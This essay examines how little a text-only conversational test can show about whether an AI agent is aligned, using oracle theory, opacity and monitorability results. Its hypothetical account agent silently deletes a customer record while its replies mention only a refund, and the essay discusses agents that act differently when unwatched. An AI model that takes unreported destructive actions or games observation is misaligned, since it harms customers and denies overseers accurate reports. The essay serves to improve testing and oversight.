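# Limits of black-box conversational testing for verifying agent alignment

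## What does a conversational test of an agent observe?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to take actions and receiving their results. The tools may let it read files, query a database or send a payment. Before a company gives such an agent real accounts to manage, it will want to know whether the agent is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as the people responsible for it intend and pursues nothing they would object to. A common and inexpensive way to check is conversational testing, in which a human or automated tester sends the agent messages and judges its replies.

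Conversational testing suits chatbots because they produce little besides replies. An agent also acts, and its replies may not reveal what it did. Testers therefore need to know how much they can conclude from the replies. Software engineers have studied a general version of this question since the 1970s, asking how much a passed test shows about a program.

### The agent loop and where evidence lies

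*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex combines the user's message with a set of instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or makes a tool call, a structured request to run a function, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, Codex runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model writes to the user. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, but someone who reads only the conversation may see only a closing line like "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the machine.

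Evidence about a run can lie in four places: the agent's replies, the tool trace, the execution environment and the internal state. Any tester can read the replies. The tool trace is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many agent failures are visible only in a record that combines such a trace with the model's reasoning. The execution environment consists of the files, databases, networks and services that the agent's actions can change. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The internal state covers the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) and, where the developer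 exposes it, its written reasoning. Even the software around the model may get only part of that reasoning. Codex, for example, receives a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

An agent's tool trace can differ from what happens in its environment. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that an agent's recorded trajectory may omit what its subprocesses did. If the agent runs a script that opens files and contacts servers, the trace may show only the command that started the script. Their system therefore records, from outside the agent, the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts.

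"Black-box testing" means testing a system by its inputs and outputs without seeing inside it. For agents the term is ambiguous, because researchers differ on what counts as an output. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the tester only to start a fresh session or to send a message and get a reply. Tool calls, logs and the database all stay hidden. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) also describes its setting as strictly black-box, but its auditor sees the arguments of the tool calls, the error messages that come back and the final outcomes. Both usages are defensible, since both hide the model's weights, but a limit that holds in one setting may not hold in the other. Conversational testing here means the narrower kind of black-box testing, done through a text-only interface, where the tester sends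 messages and sees only the agent's written replies. "Transcript" here means only those messages and replies, although Anthropic also includes tool calls and reasoning in the term.

### One transcript, two runs

For example, an agent might handle customer accounts for a subscription business, using three tools that look up accounts, issue refunds and delete records. Company policy allows a deletion only after the customer has asked for it and confirmed. The alignment property to verify is that the agent never deletes a record without permission.

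A tester poses as a customer and writes that the company charged her card $40 twice for March and that she would like the duplicate charge back. The agent replies that it has found the duplicate and refunded $40, which should arrive within five days. She thanks it and the conversation ends. The customer has two records in the database, a current one and an old one that contains a complaint. The transcript is consistent with both of the runs below.

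| Place of evidence | Correct run | Harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Duplicate charge found, $40 refunded | The same, word for word |
| Tool trace | Account lookup, $40 refund | Account lookup, $40 refund, deletion of the old record |
| Execution environment | $40 repaid, both records intact | $40 repaid, old record and complaint gone |
| Internal state | Nothing that leads to a deletion | A mix-up over the word "duplicate", or a motive for removing the complaint |

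A reader can distinguish the harmful run from the correct one using the tool trace, but can't tell why the agent deleted the record, because an honest mistake and a deliberate deletion would produce the same call. The trace may also understate the damage. If the database deletes every invoice linked to a deleted record, the customer loses those invoices too, but the trace shows only the one deletion.

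Agent developers already design tests around these differences. Google Cloud's documentation page *Evaluate Gen AI agents* separates evaluation of the final response from evaluation of the sequence of tool calls. For a refund task much like the one above, Anthropic sketches a test that grades the replies against a rubric that includes empathy and a clear explanation of the resolution, checks in the environment that the refund went through, and requires certain tool calls, including an identity check and a refund of no more than $100. A tester with a text-only interface could apply only the rubric, and not all of it, because one item is whether the reply rests on what the policy-lookup tool returned.

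### Test oracles

A test needs a way to turn what the tester sees into a verdict. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. In a conversational test, the oracle is usually a person reading the transcript or a second language model checking it against a list of criteria.

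Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, separate two ways in which an oracle can be reliable. A sound oracle passes a run only if the run was in fact correct. A complete oracle passes every run that was in fact correct. For a run $r$:

- Sound: $\text{pass}(r) \Rightarrow \text{correct}(r)$
- Complete: $\text{correct}(r) \Rightarrow \text{pass}(r)$

An oracle that is both sound and complete is perfect. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since an oracle that passes everything is complete and one that fails everything is sound. Staats and colleagues define these properties for a program and a test, but an agent can produce different runs from the same messages, so it is safer to define them for the run.

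Staats and colleagues use the term "oracle data" for the part of a program's state that an oracle considers. They write that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because an oracle that observes only some of the outputs or persistent state will miss any fault that shows up only in the rest. This reason is directly relevant to testing agents.

With a text-only interface, the oracle data is the transcript. The two runs in the example have the same transcript, so any rule that maps transcripts to verdicts must give both the same verdict. A rule that passes both has passed a harmful run and is not sound, while a rule that fails both has failed a correct run and is not complete. No text-only oracle can therefore be perfect for this property. A language-model judge whose verdict varies between readings does no better, because the variation is unrelated to the deletion.

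This argument assumes that a harmful run can produce exactly the same text as a correct one. If that happens only sometimes, the transcript is still informative. Suppose that one run in ten contains an unauthorised deletion and that the agent mentions nine in ten of its deletions. After a transcript with no such mention, the probability of a deletion falls from 10% to about 1.1% (0.01 out of 0.91). If the agent never mentions its deletions, the probability stays at 10%. The value of the text depends on how closely the agent's words match its actions, which researchers have to measure.

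A longer test can sometimes make up for observing less of the program. Staats and colleagues show this with a small program that should output, at each step, the number it received one step earlier, but mistakenly doubles each number when storing it. Its inputs are the hundred integers from -49 to 50. An oracle that checks only the output never catches the mistake in one-step tests, even if the tester tries all hundred inputs, because the doubled number is still in memory when the test ends. An oracle that also checks the memory is certain to catch it. But a single randomly chosen two-step test catches it through the output alone with probability 0.99, missing it only when the first input is zero.

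The tester of the account agent can try the same thing by asking, two messages later, to see the old complaint. If the agent looks for the record and reports that it is missing, the deletion shows up in the conversation. This works only if the tester thinks to ask about that record and the agent reports the lookup faithfully. A wider view depends on neither. Staats and colleagues prove more generally that a complete oracle that observes everything another complete oracle does, and more, detects at least as many faults on any set of tests.

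### Four conditions for finding a fault

Testing textbooks divide the path from a defect to its discovery into four conditions. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) credits the present form of this model to Li and Offutt. *Revisiting the RIPR Model*, a set of lecture slides by Johnson-Matthews, defines a fault as a static defect in the software, an error as an incorrect internal state that results from a fault, and a failure as incorrect behaviour visible from outside. In an agent, the fault may be in the model's weights, its instructions or the code of a tool. In the running example, the fault is a tendency to apply the word "duplicate" to records as well as charges.

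**Reachability.** The test must trigger the fault. A customer with only one record will not trigger it, and one who writes "charged twice" instead of "duplicate" may not either. Coverage is how much of an agent's behaviour a set of conversations can reach.

**Infection** requires the state to become incorrect. Here the agent wrongly concludes that the old record is surplus. A language model samples its output with some randomness, so the same message may lead to this conclusion in one run but not the next.

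**Propagation** requires the incorrect state to make some output or final state incorrect. The agent calls the deletion tool, which deletes the record. If the tool had required a confirmation code and rejected the call, the agent's mistaken conclusion would not have caused the deletion.

**Revealability** requires the tester to observe some of the incorrect portion. The conversational test fails this condition, although the other three hold, because the damage is in the database while the tester is reading about a refund. Lin and colleagues accept this limit for their text-only method, which cannot detect behaviour that never appears in the agent's text.

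Tests of ordinary software can also miss failures they don't check for. Du and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a monthly fee of 10 from a subscription account with a balance of 10. A one-character change to a comparison makes the program cancel the membership the customer has just paid for. The test still passes because it checks that the payment succeeded and the balance is now zero, but not whether the membership is still active.

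They then planted more than 43,000 small faults of this sort in ten open-source projects and followed them through 1.1 million test runs. Once a run executed a fault, the program's state became incorrect in 64.3% to 94.1% of cases, and the incorrect state then lasted to the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6%. Many tests still passed. Of the faults that no test caught, 18.5% to 89.4% had produced an incorrect state that a better check might have detected. These were artificial faults in conventional programs, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents. But they suggest that the last condition is a serious obstacle even when testers can inspect anything.

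### Observability and controllability

In such cases, the tester lacks observability and controllability. *Testability of Software Components* (Freedman, 1991) brought both ideas into software from the theory of dynamical systems. For an agent, observability is how far the tester can work out its state and actions from what the tester sees, and controllability is how far the tester can bring it into a chosen state. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's course page *Controllability and Observability* gives practical versions of both. Controllability is how easy it is to invoke the behaviour one wants, and observability is how easy it is to verify what the system did.

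Freedman describes a function that returns "red" for the input 0 in the first test and "green" for the same input in the fifth. The function probably depends on some hidden state that the tester has not identified. The account agent might likewise grant a refund on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday, perhaps because the database now lists the charge as repaid, or because the model sampled a different answer. The tester may not be able to tell which from the replies alone. The difference may not be a fault, since Huo and colleagues observe that an agent can give different and equally acceptable responses to the same query.

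Controllability gets less attention than observability but matters just as much for the example, because the harmful run needs a customer with two records. A tester with database access can create one in a minute, but a tester with only a chat window has to find such a customer or get the agent to set one up. Lin and colleagues had this problem with a simulated bank. Their system wrote its tests from conversations alone, and some were useless because they assumed records or account states that the database did not contain.

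Freedman's remedy is to modify the program so that its hidden state becomes an explicit input or output. He acknowledges that the tested component may then differ from the deployed one. Huo and colleagues want a theory of testability for agents that extends the two classical notions, and they regard it as a prerequisite for rigorous testing.

### Refuting and verifying

"The agent never deletes a record without permission" is a claim about every run the agent could make, so one unauthorised deletion refutes it. Verifying it by testing alone would require a correct verdict on every possible run. Freedman notes that exhaustive testing can never finish when a program has infinitely many possible inputs, as any system that accepts free text effectively does. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. This limit applies even to a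 tester with full access to the database. A tester who has only a chat window also cannot be sure that any single passed run was correct.

The two verdicts also require different properties of the oracle. A pass shows that a run was correct only if the oracle is sound, and a text-only oracle cannot be sound for silent deletions unless it fails the correct run along with the harmful one. A fail shows that a run was incorrect only if the oracle is complete. A tester who sees only text can more realistically aim for completeness, by failing a run only when the replies reveal a violation and accepting that many violations will be missed.

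Conversational tests have shown that some agents lack a property they were tested for. Lin and colleagues found real faults through text alone, including a banking agent that read out a customer's stored card details after the tester had supplied the wrong ones, and an airline agent that cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. But a fail still needs checking. The researchers manually reviewed 150 runs that a language-model judge had failed and in which a second model, which could also see the source code and tool calls, had agreed that the agent was at fault. They confirmed 86 of these failures.

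The transcript proves more in the bank case than in the airline case. When an agent reads out card details that it should have kept private, the reply is itself the violation, so the transcript is sufficient evidence. Cancelling a booking changes a database, and the transcript contains only the agent's statement that it made the change. If the account agent wrote that it had also removed the customer's old record, the tester would have good reason to fail the run, but that statement could be wrong too, and the tester would need to check the database to be sure.

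## Which alignment properties could text settle in principle?

The refund example uses one pair of runs with the same transcript, and the argument extends to any property. Let $R$ be the set of runs an agent could produce, where a run is everything that happened, including the messages, tool calls, environment states and what went on inside the model. A text-only interface is a function $f$ that turns each run $r$ into its transcript $f(r)$ and discards the rest. Text settles a property if some rule gives the right verdict for every run in $R$ using only the transcript.

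Such a rule exists exactly when no two runs in $R$ share a transcript and differ in the property. The proof takes two lines:

- If $f(r) = f(r')$ but only $r$ has the property, any rule gives both runs the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.
- If there is no such pair, all the runs behind a given transcript agree, and the rule can return the verdict they share.

Security researchers use the same mathematics, but they want the observer to fail. Wintenberg, Blischke and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language-Based Framework for Specifying and Verifying Notions of Opacity*, study when an intruder who watches a system cannot tell whether something secret has happened. Their definitions carry over if the runs that violate a property, $V$, play the part of the secret and the compliant runs, $C$, are everything else:

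- Partial opacity, $f(V) \cap f(C) \neq \emptyset$: at least one violating run looks like a compliant one, so text does not settle the property.
- Total opacity, $f(V) \subseteq f(C)$: every violating run looks like some compliant one, so no transcript can prove a violation.

For the account agent and its deletions, one silent deletion is enough for partial opacity. Whether the opacity is total depends on whether the agent could ever claim a deletion it had not made. If it could, even a transcript with a plain confession might come from a run in which the record still exists. As Yin (2026) makes explicit in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, opacity concerns only certainty. A transcript that proves nothing can still make a deletion more or less likely.

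The answer also depends on which runs are possible, and engineers can change that. Suppose the software around the agent added a notice to the chat whenever the database lost a record. $R$ would then contain no silent deletions, and since the transcript also includes the customer's request and confirmation, text would settle whether the agent had deleted anything without permission. Without such a notice, it is easy to find different runs with matching transcripts. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code, with identical prompts and final answers but different sequences of tool calls, so a grader who checks only the answer passes both.

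### Six kinds of property

Alignment properties differ in what they are about, and so in where a tester should look.

| What the property is about | Example for the account agent | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Content of replies | It never writes out a full card number | Transcript |
| Actions taken | It never calls the deletion tool before the customer confirms | Tool trace, plus the transcript for the confirmation |
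| Resulting state of the world | After a refund, all the customer's records are still there | Execution environment |
| Patterns across runs | It treats customers with a complaint on file like any others | Several comparable runs, observed through whichever channel fits |
| Situations never run | It would refuse a deletion order from a manager's hacked account | None, only inference from other runs or from how the agent works |
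| Beliefs or aims | It does not want complaints to disappear | Internal state, as far as anyone can interpret it |

Text settles the card-number property because the words alone make it true or false. Some other properties of replies, such as "It never misstates a customer's balance," also depend on facts outside the text. Two runs can have the same transcript while the customer's balance in the database is $40 in one and $400 in the other.

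The criterion also applies to richer evidence, where $f$ keeps more of the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical rule for agents, that an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object. A trace that lists deletions but not approvals can no more settle whether the agent followed this rule than a transcript can. The paper's central finding is that what the traces record matters as much to the value of such checks as how expressive the rule language is. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's execution as its tool calls together with the sequence of environment states, since the calls alone leave out behaviour that matters for security.

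A situation that was never run has no transcript, so the criterion has to compare possible agents instead of possible runs. Two agents might answer every test alike and still respond differently to an order from a hacked account. Aims raise a similar difficulty, because different aims can lead to the same words and actions. Direct evidence about aims is also the hardest to get. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) notes that most deployed agent frameworks expose tool calls and replies but not the model's internal reasoning.

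### Safety and liveness

Even a tester who sees everything must eventually stop watching, and some properties cannot be refuted by then. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction between these properties and those that a finite observation can refute. It defines a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property $P$ as a set of such runs.

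A safety property forbids some "bad thing". If a run $\sigma$ violates it, there is a point $i$ by which the violation has happened and after which nothing can repair it. With $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states and $\beta$ for any continuation:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

"The agent never deletes a record without permission" is a safety property, because restoring the record afterwards does not undo the violation.

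A liveness property demands some "good thing", and every unfinished run $\alpha$ still has a continuation that provides it:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Every approved refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property. However long the customer has waited, the money could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite test can refute the claim.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Take the smallest safety property $\bar{P}$ that contains $P$, and let $L$ be the set of all runs except those in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Then $P$ is the intersection of $\bar{P}$ and $L$. $L$ must be a liveness property, because if some unfinished run had no continuation in $L$, removing all its continuations from $\bar{P}$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$. For example, "the agent deletes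 a record when, and only when, the customer has confirmed" splits into "no deletion comes before a confirmation" and "every confirmed deletion eventually happens".

Testers can make the liveness half refutable by adding a deadline. "The refund arrives within five days" is a safety property, because if no refund has arrived by the sixth day, the property has permanently failed. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes monitors that treat a conversation as a run and check rules of this form, such as "a drift alarm fires within k steps". According to the survey, limiting the rate of false alarms over a rolling window needs a richer logic that supports arithmetic.

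These definitions assume an observer who sees the program's states. The account agent can break a safety rule at an identifiable moment without any evidence of it appearing in the transcript. To refute a safety property through text, a tester needs a transcript that only violating runs can produce.

### Properties that compare runs

"The agent behaves the same whether or not it is watched" compares different runs of the agent, so it is neither a safety nor a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, since those are properties of single runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such cases hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the complete set of runs the system can produce is one of those sets. The paper's leading example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect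 on what users with low clearance observe. The claim about watching has the same form, with signs of being watched in place of the high-clearance commands.

No single transcript can refute the claim that an agent acts the same whether or not it is watched, because an agent that does act the same could have produced that transcript, however alarming it is. Adding the full tool trace of that run would not change this. If the agent is deterministic, refuting the claim takes two runs with the same request and the same starting state, one watched and one not, in which the agent acts differently.

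Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty "k-safety" if $k$ runs are always enough to expose a violation. Their example is a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never output all of them across its runs. An account agent could fail similarly by reading out a different four digits of a sixteen-digit card number in each of four chats. Each chat would pass a check for full card numbers, but a customer who kept all four would have the whole number. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this theory to current agent guardrails and concludes that they cannot check properties that compare runs, because they judge runs one at a time.

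Because an agent's outputs are sampled, a watched and an unwatched run can differ even when watching has no effect. If the account agent deletes an old record in one run in ten under both conditions, the two runs will differ 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). The appropriate property is therefore what Clarkson and Schneider call probabilistic noninterference, which requires each visible sequence of events to have the same probability in both conditions. A single pair of runs cannot refute this property, so a tester has to compare rates over many runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, concludes more broadly that safety for such systems is probabilistic. For example, "fewer than one run in 10,000 contains an unauthorised deletion" is a claim about the whole set of runs.

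A tester can sometimes avoid comparing watched and unwatched runs by setting a stricter requirement for each run. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a service that promises a mean response time under one second. No finite set of slow runs refutes this promise, because enough quick runs could still bring the mean down, but a cap on every response time can be checked run by run. For the account agent, a tester could define correct handling of a deletion request and hold every run to that standard. An agent that always meets the standard does so whether or not it is watched. But a strict standard may fail some acceptable agents that behave the same in both conditions. The tester still needs some way to see unwatched runs, which is a serious problem if the agent can recognise a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, in that case, finitely many passed tests do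 not identify the agent's underlying alignment.

### What a monitor can decide

Researchers in runtime verification have worked out how much a tester can establish just by collecting more runs, in the case where the tester is a monitor. A monitor is a program that watches runs as they arrive and gives a verdict only when nothing that comes later could overturn it.

Some properties, such as the deterministic version of the claim about watching, require every pair of runs to be related in a particular way. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) proves that no finite collection of runs can confirm such a property, unless it is trivially true, because the next run might violate it. A finite collection can often refute such a property.

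Properties of the form "for every run there is another run that…" are harder to settle, because a finite set of runs can neither confirm nor refute them. For example, "whatever the agent does for a customer with a complaint on file, it also sometimes does for a customer without one" is a natural way to say that complaints don't count against people when the agent's behaviour is partly random. If the agent demands extra identification from a customer who has complained, and the tester has never seen it do so with anyone else, that is suspicious, but a matching run could still turn up. Even if every run so far has a match, the next may not.

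Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) prove this as a theorem in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*. They consider properties which require that for every run there is another such that a relation $F$ holds between the two at every step. No monitor can reach a verdict for or against such a property exactly when $F$ is serial, meaning that every possible state has some state it could be matched with, and non-reflexive, meaning that some state does not match itself. The complaint property meets both conditions, because any behaviour could have a match among customers without complaints, and a run with a complaint cannot be its own match.

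The theorem depends on strong assumptions: the monitor sees every event that the property mentions, the number of runs has no limit, and the verdict must be certain. "Black-box" here means that the monitor has no information about which runs the system can produce and must treat any further run as possible. Relaxing an assumption can change the result. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that if the number of runs has a fixed limit, a monitor can always decide by the time it reaches the limit. But if a tester stops at 500 runs, the verdict applies only to those runs and doesn't establish what the agent will do in the 501st. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) reports that when runs arrive one at a time without limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a property that compares runs is monitorable.

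Stucki and colleagues describe a gray-box monitor that uses an approximate model of the runs a system can produce, so its verdict has to hold only for those runs, not for every conceivable continuation. They apply it to a privacy rule under which, roughly, a program should collect only data that can affect its output. For example, the function $g(x, y) = x$ takes two numbers and ignores the second. A tester sees that $g(1, 1) = 1$ and $g(1, 2) = 1$. Without knowledge of $g$, this does not prove a violation, because changing the second number from 1 to 2 might change the output for some other first number. A tester who knows that $g$ always returns its first input can rule that out, so the same two runs prove that the function collects data it never uses.

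The gain is limited because, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, their method can detect violations of the privacy rule but can't confirm compliance. Their monitor analyses the program's code while it runs and returns "inconclusive" when the analysis is not precise enough.

Gray-box reasoning is harder for an agent because its possible runs are hard to model. If the account agent asks customers for a date of birth and passes it only to ordinary code, an engineer can read the code to see whether anything uses it. Once the date goes into the language model's prompt, it could affect any later word or tool call, and no comparable analysis rules that out. *PACE* (2026), on security for agents with tools, similarly argues that comparing runs requires an adequate model of them, and that a tool's code may not capture how the agent chooses the tool's inputs. Gray-box reasoning is therefore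 credible for the parts of an agent that are conventional software. For example, a deletion tool that rejects every call without a valid confirmation code removes some harmful runs from $R$, whatever the model does.

### Testing hypotheses

Software testers nevertheless draw general conclusions from a handful of tests, and usually they are right to. Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, explains how, in a theory that grew out of joint work with Marie Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre. A set of tests $T$ means little without an oracle $O$ to judge the results and a set of hypotheses $H$ about the program. The aim is to choose all three so that

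$$H + \text{success of } T \text{ via } O \iff \text{correctness}$$

Stronger hypotheses need fewer tests. At one extreme, the hypothesis is that the program is correct and the set of tests is empty. At the other, the tester assumes almost nothing and has to run every possible input. Practical testing lies in between, and Bernot wants testers to state the assumptions they normally leave unspoken. Two are especially common:

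- **Uniformity:** if the program is right for one input in a certain group, it is right for the whole group.
- **Regularity:** if it is right for every input up to a certain size, it is right for larger ones too.

Bernot's example is a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. A regularity hypothesis limits the tests to lists built in at most three steps, which leaves seven forms of list to try, or three without the redundant ones. These tests use up to four numbers, which can be ordered in up to 24 ways. A uniformity hypothesis for each order lets the tester try only one set of values per order. If the hypotheses are true, a few dozen tests support a claim about infinitely many lists.

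Uniformity is hard to defend where an agent's language model makes the decision. It is plausible for a sorting program, which only compares numbers, so 3 and 5 take the same path through the code as 30 and 50. The account agent's fault depends on the word "duplicate", so a tester who grouped all complaints about double charges together could miss it. Regularity is also hard to defend, because every message and tool result lengthens the prompt, and the fortieth turn of a conversation gives the model an input unlike any in a five-turn test. Both hypotheses are more reasonable for the code around the model. If a few lines in the refund tool reject any amount over $100, a tester can learn most of what there is to know about the cap by trying $99, $100, $101 and perhaps $5,000.

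Testing through a text-only interface also requires a hypothesis about the oracle, and Bernot gives an example of how one fails. A stack is a pile of items in which a program can see and remove only the top one. To decide whether two stacks are equal, the tester compares their heights, then their top items, then each item underneath as the ones above it are removed. Bernot constructs a faulty program in which two stacks agree on all of these checks but give different answers after one more item is added, because the fault appears only when exactly one item has been added since the last removal. The checks are sufficient only if the program already behaves roughly like a stack, which is what the tester is trying to establish.

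The corresponding hypothesis for the account agent is that its replies mention every deletion it makes. If that holds, text can settle the property. If it fails, the agent may have made unreported deletions no matter how many conversations it passes. Bernot regards assumptions about the oracle as very strong and recommends proving what the oracle relies on or, better, designing the program from the start so that testers can observe what they need. An automatic notice of every deletion would do this. Without one, a conversational test depends mostly on the hypothesis that the agent is honest. Anyone with access to the database can at least check that hypothesis by comparing what the agent wrote with what it deleted.

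## How much of an agent's behaviour can conversations cover?

Suppose the account agent does mention every deletion it makes, so a transcript is enough to judge any one run. The tester still has to decide which conversations to hold. If the agent deletes a record only after some unusual exchange, it will pass any test suite that doesn't include that exchange. This is a problem of coverage, which software engineers measure in several ways.

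### Coverage in ordinary software

A refund tool might make two checks before it pays. If the refund is over $100, it asks a manager for approval. If the customer's card has expired, it changes the payment method to bank transfer. Statement coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and a single $150 refund to an expired card runs them all. Branch coverage counts both outcomes of each check, so the tester also needs a case where neither condition holds, such as a $50 refund to a valid card. Path coverage counts every route through the code. These two tests follow only two of the four routes, and they would miss a fault that appears only when a manager approves a refund to a valid card. With 20 independent checks, there are more than a million routes.

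Testers can also treat a program as a machine that moves between states. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives the example of a telephone, which has states such as "idle" and "dial tone" and inputs such as lifting the receiver. Testers can aim to visit every state or to make every transition. If they have the state diagram of a simple machine, an efficient algorithm can find the fewest test sequences that cover all its transitions.

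Even tests with full coverage can miss faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found coverage an unreliable guide for code that language models write. Its test suites triggered more faults than they detected.

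### What is there to count in an agent?

Some branches in the ordinary code around an agent's model depend on the model's output. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well real projects test these branches. In the account agent, one such branch might check that the model has supplied a record number before the deletion tool runs. The projects' tests fully covered only 22% of checks on whether something is present or has the right shape, 19% of checks on size and 30% of checks on specific values or patterns.

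The model itself has no obvious equivalent of a branch. It performs much the same arithmetic on every prompt, only with different numbers, so a single "hello" runs nearly all of its code. Researchers have therefore tried counting the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. According to *RACC* (2026), those measures suit small networks but become impractical for large language models. The paper proposes measuring coverage along a few directions in the model's activations that capture safety concepts. Both approaches need access to the model's internal state.

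A tester cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, and testers would like to sort the rest into groups that the agent treats alike. But this relies on the uniformity hypothesis, which is hard to defend for a language model.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) takes a more promising approach to testing programs that a model has written from a prompt, by measuring how well the tests cover the prompt instead of the code. Test suites with higher prompt coverage tended to find more faults, even among suites of the same size. A conversational tester could similarly list the rules in an agent's instructions and check that some conversation tests each one. But that would cover only situations that the instructions mention, and they contain no rule about the word "duplicate".

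### The combination lock

No practical amount of black-box testing can reliably find some faults. In the 1950s Edward Moore described machines that work like combination locks. Each has $n$ states in a row. In each state, one input moves the machine to the next state and any other input sends it back to the start. The fault appears only in the last state, and until then the tester can't tell how far along the machine is.

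Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, use such locks to prove a limit on testing. Their tester wants to know whether an unknown machine can deadlock, meaning reach a state that accepts no further input. If the machine has $p$ possible inputs and at most $n$ states, ruling out a deadlock takes on the order of $p^{n-1}$ steps. The proof imagines a tester who stops too early:

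1. The machine never deadlocks, and the tester correctly declares it safe after fewer than $p^{n-1}$ steps.
2. There are $p^{n-1}$ different sequences of $n-1$ inputs. Each step of the test completes at most one of them, so at least one sequence has never occurred.
3. A lock with that sequence as its combination would have responded to the whole test in exactly the same way. The tester would have declared it safe too, and been wrong.

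Suppose a tester sorts everything a customer might do into 50 moves, such as asking for a refund or disputing a charge, and the account agent deletes a record only after one particular sequence of six moves. There are $50^6$ possible sequences of six moves, or about 15.6 billion. At one move per second, a test of that many moves would take 495 years.

Finding the fault takes so much testing because the tester doesn't know the combination. Anyone who knows it can demonstrate the fault in six moves, and Peled and colleagues note that checking takes far less work when the machine's structure is known. They also extend the bound from deadlocks to the general problem of checking a property of a black box.

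### The theorem's assumptions

The theorem assumes a tester with several advantages that a tester of the account agent lacks.

| Assumption | Account agent |
|---|---|
| The tester knows an upper limit on the number of states | The state includes the conversation, any saved memory and the database. Forty records that may each be present or deleted already allow about 1.1 trillion combinations |
| The tester can always reset the system to the same initial state | A new chat clears the conversation, but a deleted record stays deleted |
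| The tester knows all the possible inputs | Customers write free text, and the agent also reads tool results that the tester did not write |
| An input in a given state always has the same effect | The model samples its output |
| The tester learns whether each input was possible | The tester sees only what the agent writes |

Without these advantages, a fault is harder to rule out. If the six moves led to a deletion in only one run out of ten, the tester would have to try each of the 15.6 billion series dozens of times. Yannakakis notes that when a system moves at random and has a reliable reset, repeating a series will eventually expose any fault that series can trigger. A system whose choices work against the tester may never reveal the fault.

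The limit on the number of states matters most, because without it no finite set of tests can prove that a system is correct. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a faulty system can behave correctly for $N$ inputs and go wrong afterwards (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024, *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered*). Peleska (2008), in *A Formal Introduction to Model-Based Testing*, calls this the time-bomb problem and gives the example of a counter that eventually overflows.

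A theorem by Tsun Chow, which Peleska works through, shows that testing can prove a system behaves correctly if the tester has a correct model of how it should behave and a limit on how many states it may have. In one example, the model has two states and two inputs, and the real system may have one extra state. Eleven short tests are enough to prove that the two behave identically. But each further state the system might have multiplies the work by roughly the number of inputs, so with 50 inputs, five extra states multiply it by about 312.5 million. Vaandrager and colleagues add that Chow justified the limit by assuming that someone had carefully analysed the design, which is not black-box testing.

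A tester who knows no upper limit on the system's size can still reach a weaker conclusion. Peled and colleagues show that when testing finds no fault, either the system is correct or its size and its shortest route to a fault both exceed a bound that grows with the time spent testing. If the account agent were deterministic and easy to reset, a tester who had tried all 125,000 sequences of three moves and seen no unauthorised deletion could conclude that none of those sequences causes one.

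### Are real systems like locks?

Peled and colleagues call combination locks "rather pathological, worst case examples". They prove that for almost all machines whose transitions and outputs are chosen at random, a test of manageable length finds an error if there is one. Confirming that there is no error can still take exponentially long. The result shows that locks are rare among random machines, but not that they are rare among trained agents, which are not random machines.

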